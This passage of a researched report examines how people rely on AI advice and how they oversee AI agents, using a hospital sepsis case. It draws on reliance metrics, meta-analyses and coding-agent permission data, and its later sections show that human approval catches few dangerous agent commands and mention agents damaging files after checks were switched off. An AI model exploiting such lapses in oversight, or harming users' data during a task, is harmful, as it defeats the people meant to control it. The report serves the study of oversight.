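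Finally, a recommendation can mean that people have to justify disagreeing but not agreeing. The doctor can accept the order with one click, but she may have to enter a reason to refuse it, and if the patient then dies of sepsis she will have to explain why she ignored a correct warning. Suppose she thinks a mistake made against the AI's advice is three times as bad for her as one made by following it. She will then refuse only if she thinks the AI is more than 75% likely to be wrong, so she will follow advice that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. Laboratory experiments hardly test this, because their participants seldom have to answer to a colleague or a court.

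### Measuring reliance in 100 cases

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. But it doesn't show why people agreed. A doctor who independently reaches the same answer as the AI has not relied on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only where the person and the AI initially disagree.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do this. According to *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for both measures the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again.

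- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person stays right, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether to start treatment for sepsis.

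| First answers | Cases | What the doctor does after the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The team got 78 cases right, compared with 70 for the doctor alone and 80 for the AI alone. If she had always chosen correctly between her own answer and the AI's, she would have got 90 right, 12 more than the team did. She lost six of those 12 by rejecting correct advice and six by accepting incorrect advice.

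Her agreement rate is 90%, since she ends up with the AI's answer in every case except the six where she wrongly refused to switch and the four where she rightly kept her own answer. Another doctor who switched whenever the AI was right and never when it was wrong would also have a 90% agreement rate, and would get 90 of the 100 cases right. A third who switched in only ten of the 20 cases where the AI alone was right, and in all ten where it was wrong, would have the same agreement rate but get 70 right. A hospital that monitored only agreement could not tell these doctors apart.

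The two reliance measures determine the team's score in this example:

Team score = 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

To beat the AI, the doctor would have to raise her relative self-reliance above 60% while still accepting good advice 70% of the time. If a training course raised her self-reliance from 40% to 60% and lowered her AI reliance from 70% to 55%, she would resist bad advice better, but the team's score would fall from 78 to 77. The score counts all mistakes equally, so the hospital might still want the course if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice.

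*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) includes enough data to do this calculation for a real experiment. The 108 participants each answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice.

| | 100-case example | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 80% | 77.5% |
| Person with AI advice | 78% | 67.5% |
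| Perfect selection | 90% | 86.9% |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 41.6% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 53.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on AI. Participants did give up 94 right answers when the AI was wrong. But they also kept or gave a wrong answer in 281 cases where the AI was right, so underreliance cost them about three times as much as overreliance. (Some changes had nothing to do with bad advice. In 62 cases, people abandoned a right answer although the AI had given the right one too.)

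### Two syntheses of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest hand-compiled review of such experiments. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

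People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result varied with the task and with whether people or the AI were better at it.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
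| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Creation tasks had significantly better results than decision tasks, and MIT Sloan (2024) announced that human-AI teams showed "much potential" in creative work. However, the average for creation tasks came from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero.

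One set of experiments in the review illustrates the last two rows of the table. Similar participants used an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When they tried to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, because someone who does little better than guessing has almost no basis for overruling the AI. For a hospital, this means that the gain from combining doctors and AI, compared with using whichever is better alone, may be largest on tasks that doctors already do well.

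*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly used older AI systems that sorted cases into categories. The losses may also be disappearing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023.

A newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, counts against that hope. It covers experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. An error rate of a few per cent would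 probably not reverse results this large, but it could easily affect comparisons between small groups of studies.

Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two sets a high standard, because we pick the better one after seeing the results. A hospital doesn't always know in advance whether its doctors or its AI will do better on a given kind of case. Even if the AI is better at one decision, the hospital can't replace a doctor with it if the doctor also has to examine the patient.

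*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises another objection to the 2024 result. People learn to judge probabilities well through experience, but many experiments may give them too little chance to learn to recognize when the AI is wrong. If so, the losses are partly due to how the experiments are designed. But feedback on the ward is also slow and incomplete. The doctor may go off duty before the blood culture comes back, and a patient who recovers on antibiotics might have recovered without them.

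Both syntheses suggest dividing the work between people and AI as an alternative to AI advice. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. The few experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI had a positive but non-significant average result. The 2026 synthesis found that teams performed better where they had some division of labour, but this comparison was exploratory, and the tasks that researchers could divide may have differed in other ways. On the ward, the doctor could make the diagnosis without an AI suggestion while the AI checked every drug against the patient's kidney function and allergies, though it would still need the allergy letter to do so.

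### Doctors and AI advice

Doctors know more about their subject than most participants in these experiments, but in the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. We can't calculate the radiologists' relative self-reliance from this experiment. Every image came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many they would have rated correctly on their own.

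Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues, also from 2023, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. A doctor on the ward could make both mistakes. She might dismiss the AI when it contradicts her and become much more confident when it agrees, even though both judgments are based on the same cloudy urine.

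The later randomised trials of language models, described in the opening section, mostly compared physicians who had a model with physicians who did not, and found at most modest improvements in their decisions. For the 100 cases, such a trial could show that the team scored 78 and the doctors alone 70, but not that the doctor rightly switched in 14 cases and rightly kept her answer in four, because nobody recorded what each physician would have answered without the model.

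The same small average benefit could come from physicians who ignored the model or from physicians who made as many mistakes by following it as they avoided. A hospital should respond to these two problems in opposite ways. The simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals mentioned earlier is more informative here because it measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately.

### Adopting a wrong answer

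Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot that is often wrong. They asked participants seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

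In the first study, 121 people had no AI and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with access opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions where they didn't open it.

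When people opened a chatbot that gave wrong answers, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. Most of this is not overreliance, because many of these people would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If it affected only the people who opened it, they lost about 27 right answers per 100 times they opened it. They adopted about 80 wrong answers in those 100 cases, so roughly a third of these replaced a right answer.

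People with the chatbot did slightly better overall, scoring about 51% compared with 45.8% for people on their own. They scored 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which was about half the time. They were also much more confident (77% on average, compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. For a doctor, this confidence could be the more serious problem, since she is unlikely to order another test if she feels sure.

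In a second study, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when its answer was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. AI advice may therefore help most when a doctor is in a hurry, which is also when she has the least time to check it. However, people chose whether to use the chatbot, so these users may have differed from the others to begin with.

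In a third study of 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they became more selective rather than just more suspicious, as a hospital would want. Because they received both payment and feedback, we can't tell which made the difference. If it was the feedback, the effect will be hard to reproduce on a hospital ward.

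Shaw and Nave present these results as evidence for a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The results don't require a third system to explain them. None of the experiments included a human adviser, and people might have copied a confident classmate just as readily. The questions also favoured copying, because the wrong answer was the one people find tempting anyway. But the basic finding, that people often adopted wrong answers they could have checked with simple arithmetic, is strong.

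### What people learn from AI errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how generative AI's mistakes affect people's willingness to use it. Generative AI often fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones.

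In one experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool fails equally often in future |
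|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference (23 cents compared with 25). The last column, a simple calculation that doesn't come from the study, suggests that people reacted to errors less than they should have. Going from one error to five lowered the tool's value by 20 cents but the average bid by only six. People who had seen just one error seem to have undervalued the tool the most, although they may have bid low because they doubted they could write a good prompt or disliked the risk.

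The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not whether people accept its wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict Shaw and Nave. A doctor might use an AI less after seeing it fail and still accept whatever it says when she does use it. The result about difficulty is a little worrying for the ward, because a general reluctance to use the AI would not help her choose which tasks to give it. If the AI adds up a patient's fluids wrongly but identifies rare diseases well, she should do the sums herself and consult it about the diseases.

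### Answering first

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the doctor decide before she sees the recommendation. She can then compare it with her own answer, and the hospital gets the first answers it needs to measure reliance. But a first answer can become an anchor too, and in the small experiment with six radiologists described earlier, the order made little difference.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues) compared teams that discussed a puzzle before seeing an AI's answer with teams that saw the answer before their discussion. A few four-person student teams solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on 13. All members answered individually before they discussed the puzzle or saw the AI's answer.

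Teams that talked first were less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. They got 75% of puzzles right, compared with 79% for teams that saw the AI's answer first. With so few teams, this difference is weak evidence, and the comparison was slightly unfair because teams that talked first had one minute to consider the AI's answer while the others had two. Still, we would expect this pattern if people defend a position once they have agreed on it in front of others. A ward team that has announced a diagnosis of sepsis on its morning round might be just as reluctant to accept an AI's suggestion that the patient is bleeding.

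In the teams that talked first, discussion reduced the number of errors from 38 to 32 before they saw any AI advice, and the advice then reduced it to 19. People working alone with the AI got 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI. A second doctor may therefore be a useful safeguard, though a much more expensive one than changing the software.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think about it, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do in medicine. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with the meal pictures, using 199 participants and a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first version, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.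 Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. But it did not significantly improve accuracy overall, so people must have lost some of the benefit when the AI was right. The table implies that in those cases they were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with immediate explanations, though these figures are rough because the published averages come from a statistical model. A hospital that used forcing would make fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. That is worth doing if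 wrong advice is especially dangerous, as it probably is for a penicillin order but probably not for a routine blood test.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. However, people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a design protects people from bad advice.

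Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to replace, so the inequality may be small. Participants did not have to handle 30 alerts in a shift. A doctor who did might think during the first 30-second wait, but by the tenth she may well use the time to answer a message.

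### Explanations

The evidence suggests that explanations help the doctor accept good advice more often than they help her reject bad advice, even though they should let her see faulty reasoning. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that in a study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected how often people accepted good advice (relative AI reliance) but had no significant effect on how often they rejected bad advice (relative self-reliance). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

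Such an explanation can still improve the team's score. Suppose it raised the ward doctor's relative AI reliance from 70% to 85% and lowered her relative self-reliance from 40% to 30%. She would get 80 cases right instead of 78, but she would also follow one more piece of wrong advice. If that advice seriously harmed the patient, the change might not be an improvement overall.

The average benefit of explanations seems to be small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies of AI that explains its output and found that people performed better with it than with no support, but that explanations added little to AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. Their 2026 synthesis found larger gains over people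 working alone when the AI explained its output. This may be because generative AI writes more useful explanations than older systems did, but the comparison was exploratory and could reflect other differences between the experiments.

Doctors may do better to look at the evidence itself than at the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI are probably more inclined to check its sources. The same study also gives a reason not to measure reliance by questionnaire, since how much people said they relied on the AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

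The evidence for showing how sure the AI is is slightly better. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, people became significantly more accurate when they saw both the AI's confidence and their own. But only 18 people used each design, and the paper contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations helped, so the experiment is too weak a basis for choosing what to put on a doctor's screen.

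### Cues instead of a recommendation

A more radical remedy is for the AI to recommend nothing. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong et al., 2026) proposes giving doctors separate pieces of information that help them reason, such as what is unusual about a patient or what colleagues did in similar cases. In one prototype, a doctor must select a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis before the AI shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan.

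One study included interviews with six intensive care teams and sessions in which 25 physicians thought aloud as they decided how to treat complex sepsis cases. Some cues led physicians to consider alternatives, some helped them resolve contradictions in a case, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued cues that fitted what they were trying to do at that moment and told them something they didn't already know. This agrees with what clinicians told Zhang and colleagues about Epic's sepsis module.

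For the woman in bed 12, the cue might be "Haemoglobin has fallen from 108 to 84 since yesterday, which is unusual in sepsis." Because the cue doesn't include a recommended action, the doctor can't simply accept it. It also brings back an option the recommendation had excluded.

We don't yet know whether cues lead to better decisions. A think-aloud study can show how physicians use information, but this one was not a randomised comparison of cues with recommendations, and doctors probably think more carefully than usual when they have to say their thoughts aloud. The closest test was in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where neither questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect nor requests for feedback on its answers significantly improved their accuracy. But these participants were not physicians, and a general question is less useful than a specific fact about the patient.

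Cues also take longer to use than a recommendation, and a doctor may still read them as advice. For example, she might read Epic's display of how similar patients responded to treatment as advice on what to prescribe.

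## Action: approving, supervising and taking over from AI

If the doctor accepts the recommendation for the woman in bed 12, the order for fluids and a penicillin antibiotic enters the queue, and her safety then depends on who can still stop it. Hospitals often call this safeguard "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers four roles with very different chances of preventing harm.

| Role | What the person has to know | When they can still change the outcome | On the ward |
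|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the action | The patient's state and the effect of each step | Before any step | The nurse prepares the drug and gives it |
| Approving each step | What the step will do and which facts support it | Until they answer, if the system waits | The doctor signs the order |
| Monitoring with power to stop | What the system is doing, what it should be doing and how to stop it safely | From the first visible sign of trouble until the harm is done | The nurse watches an infusion that a program controls |
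| Reviewing afterwards | What happened and why | Until the effects become permanent | A pharmacist checks the night's orders in the morning |

The missing allergy letter shows how a person's role affects when they need information and what they can still do with it. The nurse can still stop if the patient's daughter mentions the allergy ten seconds before the drip is connected. The doctor needs to know about it when she signs, but it isn't on her screen. Once the drug is running, a severe reaction can begin within minutes, so whoever is monitoring the patient has to be near the bed and able to recognise it. The pharmacist who finds the letter at nine in the morning can only prevent a second dose.

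People can also exercise control before there is any action to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which software developers described four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the work starts: setting limits in advance and planning jointly with the AI. A hospital could set such a limit by blocking every penicillin order until somebody has confirmed the patient's allergies. This limit doesn't rely on anyone's attention, but it only protects against dangers that somebody foresaw.

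### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have stopped doing a task themselves are often slow to take over again when the automation fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it partly explains the lumberjack effect.

Suppose the woman moves to intensive care, where a program adjusts the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. She is bleeding, and as she loses blood the program increases the dose, so the pressure on the monitor stays normal. When the program reaches the highest dose it may give, her pressure drops, an alarm sounds and the nurse has to take over. She faces three delays:

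- **Detecting the fault.** For an hour the monitor showed a normal pressure, because the program was compensating for the bleeding. A nurse adjusting the dose by hand would have turned it up several times and probably wondered why.
- **Understanding it.** The nurse sees a low pressure and a maximum dose, but she doesn't know how they came about. The line may have come loose, the infection may have worsened, or the patient may be bleeding.
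- **Resuming control.** She has to switch the pump to manual, choose a dose and call the surgeon. She may not have set this drug by hand for months (how skills fade over longer periods is a separate question).

Suppose the low blood pressure will do lasting damage six minutes after the alarm. If the nurse takes one minute to reach the bed, four to find the cause and two to act, she is a minute too late. A nurse who had been adjusting the dose herself might have suspected bleeding before the pressure fell.

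A stop button would not help her, because switching off the pump would make the pressure fall faster. Being able to stop a system protects the patient only when stopping is safe or somebody is ready to take over. It would help more if the screen showed the dose next to the pressure and an alarm sounded when the dose had risen by half, well before the program reached its limit.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

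Partially automated cars put ordinary people in the monitoring role. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared this kind of driving with manual driving.

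Earlier studies had disagreed about how automation affects mental workload and where drivers look. Some found that it reduced workload, others found no change, and one found that supervising the system for a long time was more work than driving. The table gives the combined results in units similar to standard deviations. Positive numbers mean an increase during automated driving.

| Outcome | Change with automation | 95% confidence interval |
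|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload as drivers rated it | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload from heart rate, brain activity and similar signals | +0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload from performance on a reaction test | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

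There was no overall difference in workload. Drivers tended to rate automated driving as slightly easier, although the difference was not statistically significant, but their reactions to a test signal were slightly worse. Researchers usually take slow reactions to mean that a driver is busy, but Vasta and Biondi point to recent evidence that people with too little to do also react slowly. We therefore can't tell from the reaction test whether these drivers had too much or too little to do.

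The strongest result is for gaze. Drivers looked away more when the automation was on, and there was no sign that journals had left out studies with the opposite result. There were such signs for workload and for other activities. The increase in other activities also came mainly from three groups tested in simulators, and on real roads it was only 0.11 and not significant.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for something else to do. Looking away makes it harder to detect a fault. US guidelines treat single glances longer than two seconds as distracting, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time. This meta-analysis excluded studies that examined only takeovers, so we can't use it to calculate how much more slowly drivers take back control.

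Drivers look away from the road even though their job is to watch it, but a nurse with several patients has to look away from each one to care for the others. A hospital can't count on her to watch a pump continuously and also do the rest of her work.

### What users of coding agents approve and interrupt

Software developers now supervise coding agents at work every day. These are AI systems that write code and take actions such as running commands, reading files and installing software. Many agents ask permission before taking such actions, and the user can approve each one, let the agent proceed alone, or interrupt it.

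Much of the usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code. Anthropic can see how people use its product, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that they can safely give the agent more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

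Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving to monitoring. That is plausible, but people who approve each step can object by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that runs longer in each turn. Many interruptions had little to do with oversight. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent midway in about 3% of turns. We don't know how many turns needed correcting, so we can't say whether that is too few.

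The same study found less human involvement in harder work. When other companies' agents used Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it won't ask if it has confidently misread the task.

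By the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Where the checks were on, users approved 97% of requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate, like the agreement rate for AI advice, also depends on how often approval is the right choice. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%.

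Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that she would catch more dangers by reviewing plans than by reviewing single commands.

### Careful with the code, careless with the commands

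A developer can also check an agent's code carefully but approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the program. On the ward, a doctor might similarly correct every sentence of an AI-written discharge letter, then let the AI cancel a blood test with one click.

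In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people check. The heaviest users may be both the most hurried and the most likely to have heard of incidents, but the survey can't show whether this explains the result. Its sample is also far from representative. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and implausibly fast responses.

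*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. The reports leave out the times when automatic approval did no harm, so they don't show how risky it is.

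An attentive user can still approve something harmful because the prompt usually shows the command and not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever the script contains. Drug names cause the same problem. A doctor who sees "Tazocin 4.5 g" on a prepared order in the middle of the night may not remember that Tazocin is a penicillin. The order would be much easier to judge if it read "penicillin antibiotic; allergies not confirmed; scanned letters not searched".

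### How much can one person review?

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

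This result deserves some caution because Anthropic published it to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk might look harder. The decline within sessions may also be partly because people who click through quickly see more prompts, and so are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command the researchers chose to be obviously dangerous.

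We can combine these results with some assumptions to estimate what human review achieves. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests an hour and its user works eight hours a day for 100 days. That makes 48,000 requests. Suppose also that one in 500 is harmful, or 96 in all. Then

Review time = requests × seconds per request

Harmful actions let through = requests × share harmful × (1 − share caught)

The table compares four ways of reviewing. The first two catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment and all the other numbers are invented.

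| Way of reviewing | Seconds per request reviewed | Review time per day | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful actions let through in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at every request | 3 | 24 minutes | 13.6% | 83 |
| Glance at every request, at the rate seen after 50 prompts | 3 | 24 minutes | 5% | 91 |
| Read every request carefully | 45 | 6 hours | 60% | 38 |
| Read only the 5% that a program flags | 45 | 18 minutes | 54% | 44 |

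At 60 requests an hour, the user reaches the fiftieth prompt within the first hour, so the second row may apply to most of the day. Reading each request carefully cuts the harm by more than half but takes six of the eight hours, which leaves hardly any reason to use the agent.

In the last row, a program flags 24 requests a day, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the user catches 60% of the harmful requests it flags. She does nearly as well as someone who reads everything, in a twentieth of the time. About one in 28 of the requests she reads is harmful, instead of one in 500, so she has more reason to pay attention. But nobody sees the 10% of harmful requests that the program doesn't flag.

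The hospital or company could also let the program block everything it flags. Only about ten harmful actions would get through in 100 days, but the program would also stop about 2,300 harmless ones. In the last row, the person's main contribution is to tell the harmful actions from the harmless ones, though she lets some harmful ones through. Whether her review is better than automatic blocking depends on how much harm a blocked request does. It may delay a developer by a few minutes, but a blocked antibiotic order can be dangerous for a patient with sepsis.

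The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and the share of harmful requests is the hardest one to estimate. A hospital could measure the others by timing its doctors and adding a few unsafe orders to a simulated queue. It should measure the catch rate at the end of a shift as well as the beginning.

### Twice the output, with fewer human reviews

The same arithmetic applies to reviewing finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

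Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other things changed at the company too, so this does not mean that AI doubled each person's output. When He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they used AI, and with co-workers in the same months, their main estimate was smaller, at 1.46 times. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

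Reviewers' workload depends on the total number of pull requests, whatever caused the increase. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by having software do the reviewing. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of all changes, down from about 39% to 21%, and continued to approve about half of all changes without comment.

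These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more but not keeping up with the growth.

So far the company has no clear sign of damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and developers did not open more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had caught little, or the automated reviews caught as much as the human ones had. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that later developers can't understand, and He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company was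 also unusually well prepared, with no limits on AI tool spending.

An organisation that sets a target for output should therefore decide in advance who will review the extra work. If an AI tripled the number of prepared orders on a ward and the hospital increased its number of pharmacists by half, each pharmacist would have twice as many orders to review. The number of completed orders would look like a success, but it would not show that the pharmacists had started approving orders without reading them.

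### Deciding what to delegate

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. Instructions from people who seemed to be experts in the task led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for novices, possibly because experts give clearer instructions.

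This division makes sense when the details of execution don't affect the goal, but on the ward they often do. For example, a doctor might decide that the woman needs a broad-spectrum antibiotic and leave the choice of drug to the AI. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, that choice is the most dangerous part of the plan.

How much people say they would delegate depends on the task. Wu and colleagues describe a survey of 448 Microsoft developers who would accept less AI autonomy in work they were responsible for and more in work they found demanding. These preferences can conflict, since a difficult diagnosis is both demanding and the person's responsibility. Wu and colleagues also ran their own survey of how much autonomy developers actually gave their agents, and found that it varied more between developers than between activities. People may have a usual level of delegation that they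 don't adjust much to the task.

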